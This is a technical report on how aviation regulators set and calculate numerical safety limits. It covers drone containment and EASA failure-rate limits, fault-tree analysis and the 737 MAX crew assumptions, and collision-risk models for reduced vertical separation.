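The ground risk class covers the area under the planned flight and a buffer around it. A drone inspecting a remote pipeline may be at SAIL II and still have enough battery to reach a town. SORA therefore has a separate requirement for containment, meaning the equipment and procedures that keep a failing aircraft from leaving that area.

A fly-away happens only if the operator loses control, the aircraft stays in the air instead of crashing within the buffer, and the containment fails. If the pipeline drone has a lethal area of 100 square metres and the surrounding land averages just under 5,000 people per square kilometre, a crash there would kill about 0.5 people. To keep deaths from fly-aways below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the drone may fly away at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. At SAIL II it may lose control 10⁻² times per hour, so no more than one loss of control in 5,000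 may become a fly-away. At SAIL IV the limit would be one in 50.

The official tables follow this pattern. For a three-metre drone that roofs will not stop, next to land with that density, EASA requires medium containment at SAIL II and low containment at SAIL IV. The adjacent land extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at full speed, but at least five kilometres and at most 35. Here SORA does use the average density, because nobody can predict which way a runaway drone will go.

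The rule quoted in sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021) requires the designer to demonstrate that the probability of leaving the operational volume is acceptable when the neighbouring area is much more dangerous than the flight area. But EASA accepts a qualitative argument that no single "probable" failure (one likely to happen at least once in the life of each aircraft) will cause an escape, so the designer can pass this test without estimating a fraction such as one in 5,000. ARPAS-UK's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a paper from the British drone industry, reports a consensus among manufacturers and operators that the assumed fly-away probabilities are unrealistic and not based on real data.

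Containment equipment also brings risks. A system that cuts the motors at the boundary protects the town, but if it triggers by mistake, the aircraft falls on whoever is below. For operations at SAIL V and VI, EASA considers such a false activation catastrophic.

### Limits for individual failures

Numbers return in full at the two highest grades. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2025) tells manufacturers how to show that conventional systems are safe enough for SAIL V and VI; it does not cover machine learning. EASA derived the limits in much the same way as British regulators did for Concorde:

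| Step | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the ground per hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Losses of control per hour, from all causes | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Losses of control from technical failures (10 per cent) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Each of 10 catastrophic failure conditions | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

As in the JARUS guidance, a catastrophic failure condition is one expected to kill at least one person. As with airliners, no single failure may cause such a condition, and the developers must work to assurance level B, the second most rigorous in aviation. Hazardous conditions, such as losing the aircraft where it is unlikely to kill anyone, may occur at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour at SAIL V and 10⁻⁶ at SAIL VI. Major conditions may occur at most 10⁻⁴ times per hour at both.

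At SAIL V, the first two rows imply that about one in ten losses of control kills someone, since 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 0.1. One sentence in EASA's explanatory note mistakenly gives 0.1 as the probability that a loss of control will *not* be fatal. EASA's replies to comments state the probability correctly.

Even so, EASA classes a loss of control at SAIL V as catastrophic unless the manufacturer can show that it is unlikely to kill anyone. It argues that a one-in-ten chance of a death is too high to say that no death is expected. This classification extends the ban on single failures to faults that would usually be harmless, but it applies one limit to failures with very different consequences. Ten conditions that were each certain to kill someone, at 10⁻⁷ per hour each, would cause 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, which is the entire target and leaves nothing for pilot error or weather. A commenter, S. Pizziol,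 noticed this and proposed limits of 10⁻⁸ for failures that would kill and 10⁻⁷ for those that only cause a loss of control. EASA kept the single limit as a simplification.

Manufacturers can sometimes get a crash classified as less severe. If the aircraft takes off from a fenced site with no bystanders, EASA may accept a crash there as hazardous rather than catastrophic. It may do the same when air traffic puts an operation at SAIL VI but the ground below is nearly empty, and the limit for a crash is then a hundred times looser. A parachute can also help, but a failure that caused a loss of control and disabled the parachute would count as catastrophic, because the operator has already used the parachute to obtain a lower grade.

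### The tenth and the ten

Two numbers in this derivation are conventions. EASA assumes that technical failures cause 10 per cent of losses of control, and that an aircraft has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, the traditional figure for general aviation. It concedes that technical failures may cause a larger share on drones, which are more automated and give the remote crew less authority, but says it has no data to support a different figure. It also concedes that a complex drone may have more than ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions.

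Changing the assumptions changes the limit for each condition as follows:

| Technical share | Catastrophic conditions | Limit at SAIL V | Limit at SAIL VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 50% | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50% | 50 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

The limit loosens as the technical share grows, while adding conditions tightens it. If both grow fivefold, EASA's figures stay the same. EASA relies on a similar offset when it says that the two numbers are probably correlated and the resulting limits therefore adequate. Automation plausibly increases both, since each task taken from the pilot becomes a function that can fail, but there is no reason to expect them to grow by the same factor. A drone with 50 catastrophic conditions and a technical share of 20 per cent would need a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁸ at SAIL V, two and a half times stricter than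 EASA's.

EASA calls the 10 per cent share conservative, and it is conservative as a cap on technical failures. Suppose technical failures cause half of a drone's losses of control, and the drone just meets the SAIL V cap of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The other causes then also add up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the total is 2 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of what SORA permits. As with the airliner rules, a fixed 10 per cent share is most restrictive for aircraft with no pilot.

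The assumption of ten conditions errs in the other direction. With 50 conditions at 10⁻⁷ per hour each, technical failures could cause 5 × 10⁻⁶ losses of control per hour, half of what SAIL V permits. The operation would then meet its target only if all other causes together stayed within the other half, but EASA's derivation allows them nine tenths. With 100 conditions, technical failures alone could reach the SAIL V limit. The count also depends on the analyst, who may list the loss of thrust as one condition or divide it into several, each allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour.

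The little available evidence suggests that the limits are demanding. Oh and Yoon used a published estimate, based on actual data, of about 30 system failures per million flight hours. That is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, thirty times the technical allowance at SAIL V. But not every system failure leads to a loss of control, and one estimate cannot describe drones in general. Oh and Yoon add that manufacturers do not publish precise figures and that most researchers have relied on expert opinion.

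### The dispute over the limits

EASA's 2024 consultation draft gave the limits without their derivation, which is partly why commenters called them arbitrary. Michel Allouche, one of the 12 commenters, tried to reconstruct them. He obtained EASA's numbers by assuming that technical failures cause 10 per cent of losses of control and that there are ten failure conditions. Assuming 100 conditions instead made the limits ten times stricter, while attributing all losses of control to technical failures made them ten times looser than EASA's. He concluded that nobody could validate any of these sets of assumptions, because there was no historical evidence for the share of losses caused by technical failures and the number of conditions depends on the design.

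EASA responded with the explanatory note, which confirms his first guess. But EASA does not answer his objection there that the assumptions cannot be validated. It promises to review them when it has more accident data and experience in service.

Some of the proposed alternatives were worse. JEDA, another commenter, suggested a limit of 10⁻⁵ for each catastrophic condition at SAIL V, which is the rate SORA permits for loss of control from all causes together. Ten such conditions could then cause ten times as many losses of control as SORA permits.

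Allouche made a better proposal, which was to fix the technical share according to the level of automation and limit only the sum of all catastrophic conditions. A manufacturer with a simple design could then allow each condition a higher rate. Thales and the engineering firm ANZEN also wanted credit for a low total. EASA repeated its reason for giving airliner systems fixed allowances. It added that the number of conditions is hard to predict early in a project and that its procedures for correcting in-service faults deal with one failure condition at a time. These are good reasons to give designers individual limits, but they do not rule out adding up the probabilities once the analysis is complete, which would reveal an aircraft with far more than ten conditions.

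Thales also pointed out that 10⁻⁸ is the figure for crewed aeroplanes heavier than about 2,700 kg, whereas the drones in question weigh at most 600 kg. EASA replied that the two limits protect different people. It cites a JARUS comparison in which crewed aircraft cause about one death on the ground for every hundred fatal accidents, whereas SAIL VI assumes one for every loss of control. It adds that bystanders expect more safety than the passengers of a light aircraft do. The first argument is sound for a large drone over a crowded city but weak for a small drone that is at SAIL VI only because of air traffic, although the hazardous classification eases the requirement somewhat in that case.

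EASA kept the catastrophic limits and relaxed only the development assurance level for major failures, from C to D. JEDA objected that drone components are so new that their suppliers often do not know how reliable they are. EASA replied that if nobody knows a component's failure rate, the manufacturer must assume that it will probably fail, and that the component may be unsuitable for SAIL V or VI.

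## Calculating equipment failure rates with fault trees

No ordinary flight computer can meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour by itself. *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (Annighoefer, Reinhart et al., 2021) puts realistic hardware failure rates at about 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten thousand times the limit. Designers therefore install two or more of each critical component and calculate how often all of them would fail together. The result depends heavily on whether the components fail independently.

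### The procedure in order

SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, describes the usual procedure in ARP4761A, the December 2023 edition of its safety assessment guidelines. The FAA accepts the ARP4761 methods in AC 25.1309-1B, its 2024 guidance on equipment failures. The work runs in this order:

1. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list what the aircraft has to do, such as control its pitch, and ask what happens if each function stops or goes wrong. They class every resulting failure condition by severity, which determines how often it may occur.
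2. In a preliminary system safety assessment, they take a proposed design and work out how reliable each part must be and which parts must stay separate.
3. With a fault tree or a Markov model, they calculate the probability of each serious failure condition from the failure rates of the parts.
4. In a common-cause analysis, they look for events that could defeat several parts which the calculation treats as independent.
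5. In the final system safety assessments, they check the finished design against the limits. An assessment of the whole aircraft then combines the systems, because several failures that are minor separately can be hazardous together.

These steps overlap, and common-cause analysis usually starts with the first design. The FAA calls the first step, identifying failure conditions, "necessarily qualitative" and relies on experienced engineers to make the list complete. If they overlook a failure condition, nobody calculates its probability. Engineers can consult decades of service records when they list the failure conditions of an airliner's brakes, but they have no such records for a function that replaces a pilot's judgement.

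### Two flight computers

A fault tree starts from one failure condition and works down to its causes. When any one of several causes can produce the failure, the engineer joins them with an "or" gate and, if they are rare, adds their probabilities. When all of them must happen, the engineer uses an "and" gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their probabilities.

The rates at the bottom of the tree come from a failure modes and effects analysis, which works upwards from the ways each part can fail to the effects of each failure. The FAA considers it impractical to analyse every piece of a modern microcircuit exhaustively. Engineers often analyse whole functions instead and compensate with cautious assumptions, for example that every failure of a unit has the effect they are worried about.

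Suppose that an aircraft has two flight computers, that either can fly it, and that losing both is catastrophic. Each fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and both are working at the start of a one-hour flight. The probability that both fail is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

a tenth of the 10⁻⁹ limit. Now suppose that 1 per cent of failures strike both computers at once, perhaps because they share a cooling system. The shared cause needs its own branch under an "or" gate:

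0.01 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷.

The design's failure probability is now a hundred times the limit. Adding a third computer on the same cooling system would hardly help. The probability of all three computers failing independently would be 10⁻¹⁵, but the total would stay at 10⁻⁷.

For the two-computer design to meet the limit, no more than about one failure in 11,000 can affect both computers. Nobody could confirm such a small share from service records, because 11,000 failures at 10⁻⁵ per hour would take 1.1 billion hours of computer operation. The 1 per cent in the example is only an illustration. The FAA gives no standard share in its guidance and asks engineers to look for the causes of shared failures.

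Engineers check whether failures are independent in three ways. In a zonal analysis, they go through the aircraft compartment by compartment and check whether a leak or a badly routed cable could disable neighbouring equipment. In a particular risk analysis, they trace the damage that outside events such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning could cause. In a common mode analysis, they look for mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part. This work usually leads to a change in the design, such as a second cooling system. It does not produce a measured probability that the remaining failures are independent, so the accuracy of the 10⁻¹⁰ figure depends on how thorough the search was.

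The FAA says that data on component failure rates are also usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, so it may accept a result up to three times the 10⁻⁹ limit. That tolerance covers modest errors in the rates but is far too small to cover a missed common cause.

### Failures that nobody notices

The calculation assumed that both computers were working at take-off. Suppose instead that the second computer is a standby, that it gives no sign when it fails, and that mechanics test it every 100 hours. By the end of that period the probability that it has already failed is 100 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻³. The probability of losing both computers on the last flight before the test is then

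10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸.

The average over all the flights between tests would be about half that figure. The FAA's worked example uses the full interval, which is more cautious.

| Assumption about the two computers | Probability of losing both in an hour | Compared with 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, both working at take-off | 10⁻¹⁰ | One tenth |
| 1% of failures strike both | 10⁻⁷ | 100 times |
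| Independent, standby untested for 100 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 10 times |
| Standby untested for 100 hours, and 1% strike both | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 110 times |

Testing the standby every ten hours would reduce the third design's failure rate to 10⁻⁹, but it would barely improve the fourth design, because the shared cause is responsible for most of its failures.

Until September 2024, US rules limited only the combined probability. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule change that took effect that month, also requires manufacturers to eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical. If a hidden failure and one further failure would together be catastrophic, the hidden failure must also have a probability of at most one in 1,000, and the remaining risk once it has happened must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour or less.

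In one of the FAA's examples, a part fails 4 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour and goes unchecked for 1,000 hours. The second failure needed for a catastrophe is so rare that the probability of both is 10⁻⁹ per 2.5-hour flight, which is within the old limit. The FAA still rejects the design, because by the end of the interval one aircraft in 250 would have an undetected fault that leaves it one failure away from a catastrophe. The standby computer tested every 100 hours just meets both new limits but exceeds the old one by a factor of ten, so engineers have to check all three.

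A Markov model represents the timing and order of failures more directly than a fault tree. The engineer lists the states the system can be in, here "both working", "one working" and "none working", and gives each change of state a rate. The system moves from "both working" to "one working" at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and from "one working" to "none working" at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and repairs reverse these changes. Over one hour without repairs, the model gives the same probability that both computers fail as the fault tree, 10⁻¹⁰.

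Fault trees and Markov models differ when the order of failures matters. Suppose a monitor shuts down a computer that misbehaves. The two failures are dangerous only if the monitor fails first, because otherwise it will already have shut the computer down. A simple "and" gate in a fault tree includes both orders, which doubles the calculated risk if both parts are working at the start of the flight. A Markov model includes only the dangerous order, but it grows quickly with the number of parts. Twenty parts that can each be working or failed have more than a million combinations. The FAA recommends Markov models where a fault tree is hard to use.

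### The ban on single failures

Engineers also use the tree to find every minimal combination of events that causes the failure condition. If a combination contains only one event, the design breaks the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. The FAA tells engineers to assume that any one part will fail on any flight, even if its claimed failure rate is 10⁻¹². One exception is a failure that any experienced person would agree simply would not happen, but the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue for this exception. Engineers also need not assume a single failure that is catastrophic only in extremely remote operating or weather conditions. The FAA may accept other justified combinations of a failure and such conditions case by case.

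The FAA also counts a set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. When Bombardier asked for a definition limited to single parts, the FAA refused because it wanted common-cause failures to count. The two computers with shared cooling therefore fail the rule even if the shared cause accounts for only one failure in 11,000.

The ban on single points of failure is useful even with a numerical limit. Engineers can check a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ against service records, but they have no comparable records for a part that supposedly fails once in ten billion hours. Requiring two failures lets them calculate a very small probability from rates they can check. They still have to argue that the failures are independent, and the ban at least puts the burden of that argument on the manufacturer.

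This burden may be hardest to meet for an autonomous aircraft's sensors. The FAA's examples of common causes include a sensor that supplies several systems. Three flight computers that all rely on one satellite navigation receiver are not independent if a wrong position can crash the aircraft.

### Why software gets no probability

A computer's circuits can break at random, but its software does not wear out. A programming error is there from the first flight and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur. If those inputs occur once in ten million hours, one could still say that the software fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. But developers correct the errors they know about, and nobody knows which inputs trigger the others or how often those inputs occur.

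Duplication does not help against such errors, because two flight computers that run the same program and receive the same inputs fail together. An error triggered once in ten million hours would add as much to the actual failure rate as the shared cooling system does, but the rate calculated from the fault tree would still be 10⁻¹⁰.

Developers also cannot find every error by testing. Ten sensor readings with a thousand possible values each have 10³⁰ combinations, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 30 trillion years. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems is impossible or impractical, and relies instead on development assurance. This is planned work, such as reviewing requirements and tracing each one to the code and tests, that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors.

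The severity of a failure sets the level of rigour: A for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for those with no effect on safety. Developers follow ARP4754 for aircraft and systems, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. Annighoefer and colleagues explain that each level has mandatory requirements and test coverage.

One good reason for this convention is that any failure rate an engineer assigned to unproven software would be a guess, and a low enough guess would make almost any design pass. If the tree included such rates, a manufacturer could also use very reliable hardware to offset careless programming. Development assurance prevents this trade and deals with the mistakes themselves. The FAA also considers the safety record of airliners built this way acceptable.

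There is no established way to convert a development assurance level into a failure rate. Tables often show level A next to 10⁻⁹ because both apply to catastrophic conditions, but this does not mean that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. If engineers leave software errors out of the fault tree, the result is the same as if they had given those errors a probability of zero. The calculated probability then covers only hardware failures, but is easy to mistake for the probability of the whole failure condition.

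An invented number would be no better than an omitted one, so it is reasonable to keep guesses out of the tree, but the tree's result should not be treated as complete. The omission matters more as software takes over more of the flying. In *CPS Engineering*, an analysis from the aerospace company Thales, Ledinot (2021) observes that safety engineering has mainly dealt with component failures. He argues that overlooked interactions between parts are becoming just as serious a concern in connected, software-heavy systems. In such cases every part may work as specified, so there is no component failure rate to put in the tree.

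### Where the pilot enters

When engineers judge how severe a failure is, they consider what the crew could do about it. They may also rely on the crew to take corrective action or to carry out routine checks that reveal hidden failures. The analysis can treat a reasonable corrective action as certain to succeed, but only after the manufacturer has verified that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can be expected to respond in time.

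The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined how this worked for the Boeing 737 MAX in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The report concerns MCAS, a function that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving its horizontal stabiliser. MCAS activated in manual flight with the flaps up when either of two sensors measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

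Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it should not, pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it immediately with the normal controls and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore classed the failure condition as major, which permits a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so under this classification it did not rule out a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

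Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The test pilots felt the heavier controls and saw the trim wheel turn, but did not get the stall warning or the messages about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes that the fault would also produce.

The NTSB found that crews who faced the real fault on three flights responded differently from each other and from what Boeing had assumed. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots countered MCAS repeatedly before they switched off the electric trim, and they landed safely. On the same aircraft's next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed with 189 people aboard. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched off the electric trim, but it was probably back on when MCAS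 activated a final time. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

A rough calculation shows how reliable the pilots had to be for the analysis to hold. If MCAS went wrong 10⁻⁵ times per hour and a wrong response was fatal, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts to keep the catastrophe rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, two crashes would be expected in about two billion flight hours, more than thirty times the 60 million that a successful type might fly in its lifetime. Either the crews were less reliable than this or the fault was much more common than its classification allowed. The NTSB's findings support at least the first explanation.

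The NTSB asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. The FAA's 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts wrongly or not at all, and to change the system or the task where necessary. It still allows them to count a reasonable crew action as successful.

This allowance does not apply to an aircraft with no pilot to credit. If nothing else could stop an unwanted nose-down command, the condition would be classified as catastrophic instead of major. A stricter numerical limit would apply, as would the ban on single failures, so the design could not allow one faulty sensor to trigger the command. The development assurance level for the function would normally rise from C to A.

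The designer would probably add an automatic monitor to do what Boeing expected the pilots to do. The monitor needs its own branch in the fault tree, and because it rarely has to act, its failures can go unnoticed. If the function misbehaves at 10⁻⁵ per hour and the monitor fails at the same rate but is tested only every 100 hours, the combined probability is again 10⁻⁸. Testing the monitor before every flight would solve that problem, but it would not protect against a sensor fault that gives both the function and the monitor wrong data.

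When two sensors disagree, the monitor can detect a fault but can't identify which reading is false. It can switch the function off, if the aircraft can fly safely without it, or the designer can add a third sensor and have the monitor take a majority vote. Either way, software makes the decision that Boeing left to the crew. Boeing's analysis in effect assigned the pilots a failure probability of zero, and a conventional fault tree would do the same for errors in the monitor's software.

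## Calculating mid-air collision risk with a formula

A fault tree describes the equipment of one aircraft, but a mid-air collision involves two. For airliners cruising on known routes, analysts can use a formula to calculate the expected rate of collisions. The British researcher P. G. Reich developed it in the 1960s to work out how far apart aircraft over the ocean needed to fly. Regional monitoring agencies still use versions of it every year to check whether their airspace meets a target level of safety.

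### The vertical formula

Reich treated each aircraft as a box that follows its assigned track with small random errors. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) illustrates that two boxes collide only if they overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically at the same moment. The vertical form of the model concerns aircraft on the same route whose assigned heights differ by 1,000 feet. When one passes above another, they briefly overlap lengthwise. They collide if they also overlap sideways at that moment and their height errors have eliminated the 1,000-foot separation.

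Moek and Smeltink (2007), in *Revised Pre-Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean Region*, applied the model to African airspace for the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory. They converted every kind of passing into an equivalent number of passings between aircraft flying in opposite directions, which gives

N = 2 × P_z × P_y × n × K

K = 1 + ẏ/(2V) + (λ_xy/λ_z) × ż/(2V).

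| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Africa |
|---|---|---|
| N | Fatal accidents per flight hour from loss of vertical separation | To be calculated |
| P_z | Probability of vertical overlap: height errors bring two aircraft on adjacent levels within one aircraft height of each other | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| P_y | Probability of lateral overlap: two aircraft on the same route are within one wingspan of each other sideways | 0.106 |
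| n | Passing frequency: equivalent opposite-direction passings per flight hour | 0.1241 |
| λ_xy, λ_z | Diameter and height of an upright cylinder that stands for the average aircraft | 173.5 and 51.1 feet |
| V | Average ground speed | 464 knots |
| ẏ, ż | Average sideways and vertical speeds of one aircraft relative to the other | 20 and 1.5 knots |

The 2 is there because one collision counts as two accidents. K allows for aircraft that drift into each other from the side or from above while they pass. It comes to 1.027 here, because aircraft that approach each other at 928 knots pass in about a fifth of a second. If one overtook the other at 20 knots, K would be about 2.25. The result is

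2 × (1.0 × 10⁻⁹) × 0.106 × 0.1241 × 1.027 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ fatal accidents per flight hour,

about a ninetieth of the limit that applied.

More accurate navigation increases the calculated risk, because aircraft that keep exactly to the centre of a route pass directly over one another. Moek and Smeltink assumed that aircraft used satellite navigation for half of the flying time. P_y would be 0.049 with no satellite navigation and 0.237 with satellite navigation throughout. Pilots can reduce the risk by flying slightly to one side, but nobody knew how many did, so the calculation leaves this out.

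### Halving the vertical separation

Pressure altimeters lose accuracy with height, so in 1960 authorities doubled the vertical separation between aircraft above 29,000 feet to 2,000 feet. According to ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), the fuel shortages of the 1970s gave them a reason to reconsider, because a smaller gap would let more aircraft use the airspace efficiently. Earlier attempts had failed mainly because nobody had a clear method for assessing the risk. In 1988, after six years of national studies based on collision risk models, an ICAO panel concluded that a 1,000-foot separation was technically feasible up to 41,000 feet. The North Atlantic adopted this "reduced vertical separation minimum" (RVSM) first, in 1997, and the rest of the world followed.

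The national studies proposed targets between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, mostly by projecting past accident rates forward to about the year 2000 and assigning a share of the result to vertical collisions. ICAO settled on 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for technical risk, which covers only aircraft that fail to hold their height accurately. Planners for the North Atlantic added an overall limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for loss of vertical separation from any cause, including mistakes by pilots and controllers, and this is now the usual target worldwide. The National Academies point out that this target differs from the 10⁻⁹ used in designing aircraft systems.

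ICAO then worked backwards from the technical limit to a requirement for aircraft. It assumed 2.5 passings per flight hour and a lateral overlap probability of 0.058, both meant to allow for future traffic and navigation:

2.5 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ (2.5 × 0.058) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸.

This is the highest vertical overlap probability that ICAO permits, and the standards for altimeters and autopilots are derived from it. The calculation omits the factor of two that appears in Moek and Smeltink's formula. Omitting it is correct if each passing is counted once for each aircraft, and including it is correct if each passing is counted once per pair. Passing frequencies from different reports may therefore differ by a factor of two only because of how passings were counted.

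In *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues (2025) examined halving the vertical gap again, to 500 ft, using heights from satellite navigation instead of air pressure. They found that this could theoretically meet the target by a small margin. Jamming, false satellite signals and the effect on existing collision-avoidance equipment remain obstacles.

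### The far tail of the height errors

Analysts estimate P_z by measuring the height errors of individual aircraft, fitting a curve to them and extrapolating to errors that they have rarely or never seen. They do not measure P_z directly because, at ICAO's limit, they would have to compare about 59 million pairs of aircraft to expect one overlap.

Suppose that 2 in 1,000 errors exceed 300 feet, which is the most that ICAO allows. One analyst fits a normal (bell-shaped) curve to that share and another fits a double-exponential curve, on which each further 100 feet makes an error about eight times rarer. For aircraft 50 feet high, the curves give these probabilities:

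| Event | Normal | Double exponential | ICAO's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error over 300 feet | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Error over 500 feet | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Error over 650 feet | 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Overlap of two aircraft 1,000 feet apart | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The curves agree at 300 feet, but their overlap probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 6,000. With ICAO's traffic assumptions, the technical risk would be 3 × 10⁻¹³ on the normal curve and 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, about three quarters of the limit, on the other.

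Two aircraft can meet only if their altitude errors add up to about 1,000 feet. If errors follow a normal curve, this is most likely to happen when each aircraft is 500 feet off. Errors of 900 and 100 feet are just as likely as two errors of 500 under a double-exponential curve, so one very bad altimeter is enough to bring the aircraft together.

A large sample can distinguish these two curves. Among 100,000 independent measurements, the double-exponential curve predicts about three errors over 500 feet and the normal curve predicts none. But a curve that fits well out to 500 feet may still be wrong at 900. Besides the limits in the table, ICAO restricts the share of errors between 950 and 1,050 feet, so an aircraft population needs more than good average accuracy to pass.

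The measurements are also not independent, because a faulty altimeter gives a wrong height on every flight. ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting of the Regional Airspace Safety Monitoring Advisory Group* (2026) mentions 278 aircraft in which North American and Pacific monitors found large altimeter errors between 2016 and 2026. The crew cannot see such an error, since the display shows the assigned height, and the transponder normally sends controllers the same wrong figure. Monitors therefore need a measurement of the aircraft's true height that does not rely on its altimeter. The Middle East's monitoring agency, MIDRMA, proposes to accept an aircraft after five valid readings derived from its position broadcasts. Five readings can reveal a constant altimeter error but are very unlikely to detect one that occurs on one flight in a thousand.

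Moek and Smeltink's own estimate of P_z depended heavily on the method. In 2005 the first African assessment put it at 1.61 × 10⁻⁸, just inside ICAO's limit. Two years later they obtained a value about fifteen times lower, because they had replaced a cautious approximation, used to combine the errors of different aircraft, with a numerical calculation. They also had newer height data, but they say that new data tend to raise the estimate.

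### Technical and operational risk in 2025

Operational risk, the other part of the total, comes mainly from aircraft that are at the wrong level altogether. For example, a control centre may hand over an aircraft at 33,000 feet when the next centre expects it at 31,000. For each such event, a group of experts judges how many minutes the aircraft spent unprotected at a wrong level and how many levels it crossed. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency then multiplies the total minutes by the calculated risk per minute, and the total levels crossed by the calculated risk per crossing.

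A minute at the wrong level is dangerous because no vertical separation remains to allow for height errors. With the double-exponential errors above, two aircraft assigned to the same level would overlap vertically 46 per cent of the time. At the same rate of passings, one minute at the wrong level carries as much risk as about 580,000 hours at the correct level.

ICAO's report gives these estimates for 2025, in units of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. The last column counts reports of both vertical and horizontal deviations.

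| Airspace | Technical | Operational | Total | Flight hours per reported deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 0.09 | 7.96 | 8.05 | 7,823 |
| Japan | 0.35 | 2.86 | 3.21 | 19,067 |
| Australia and neighbours | 0.10 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 11,013 |
| Indonesia | 0.15 | 2.03 | 2.17 | 4,349 |
| China | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 9,336 |
| Southeast Asia | 1.36 | 0.46 | 1.82 | 46,259 |
| South Asia and Indian Ocean | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.14 | 36,979 |

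Technical risk is within its limit everywhere. Operational errors account for most of the risk in the first five rows, and they alone put the Pacific over the target. Technical risk is the larger share in the last two rows, but controllers and crews also report deviations least often there. Centres such as Delhi, Dhaka and Hanoi sent so many monthly returns of zero that the monitors raise the possibility of under-reporting. Myanmar sent no reports of height deviations for 2025. A low operational figure may mean few errors or few reports, and the formula cannot show which.

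The same problem affects the Middle East, where MIDRMA's *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026) puts technical risk at 0.09 × 10⁻⁹ and total risk at 0.93 × 10⁻⁹. During the year the agency received only three reports in the categories that cover crew actions, controllers' errors and collision-avoidance alerts. At the rate reported in ICAO's Asia area, Middle Eastern traffic would have produced about 23 reports of crew actions and alerts alone. MIDRMA says that the lack of reports "severely undermines" the operational estimate. In Africa, Moek and Smeltink found that total risk, of which technical risk made up less than 0.2 per cent, exceeded the target threefold even though under-reporting had probably lowered the estimate.

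The operational estimate also varies a lot from year to year. Between the North American mainland and Hawaii, reported height deviations rose from 40 in 2024 to 42 in 2025, but the estimated risk fell from 15.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ as the total duration of the deviations halved. ICAO's combined estimate for the Pacific and Japan is 5.67 × 10⁻⁹, which is over the target. With 3.84 million flight hours a year, that means one collision about every 92 years, compared with every 104 years at the target rate, so nobody can check such figures by counting collisions.

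### What changes for a low-flying drone

*Collision risk quantification for pairs of recorded aircraft trajectories* describes such formulas as suited to monitoring simple airspace. Aircraft there follow known routes, fly steadily and make independent errors, and the technical formula assumes that they do not react to other traffic. None of these assumptions holds for a small drone inspecting power lines 100 metres above the ground.

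Analysts count passings using the times at which aircraft report over fixed points. These records can be poor even for airliners. Moek and Smeltink lacked usable traffic data from 16 of the 30 participating African control regions. Helicopters, gliders and light aircraft near the ground often file no flight plan, and some carry no transponder, so analysts may have no records from which to count their passings.

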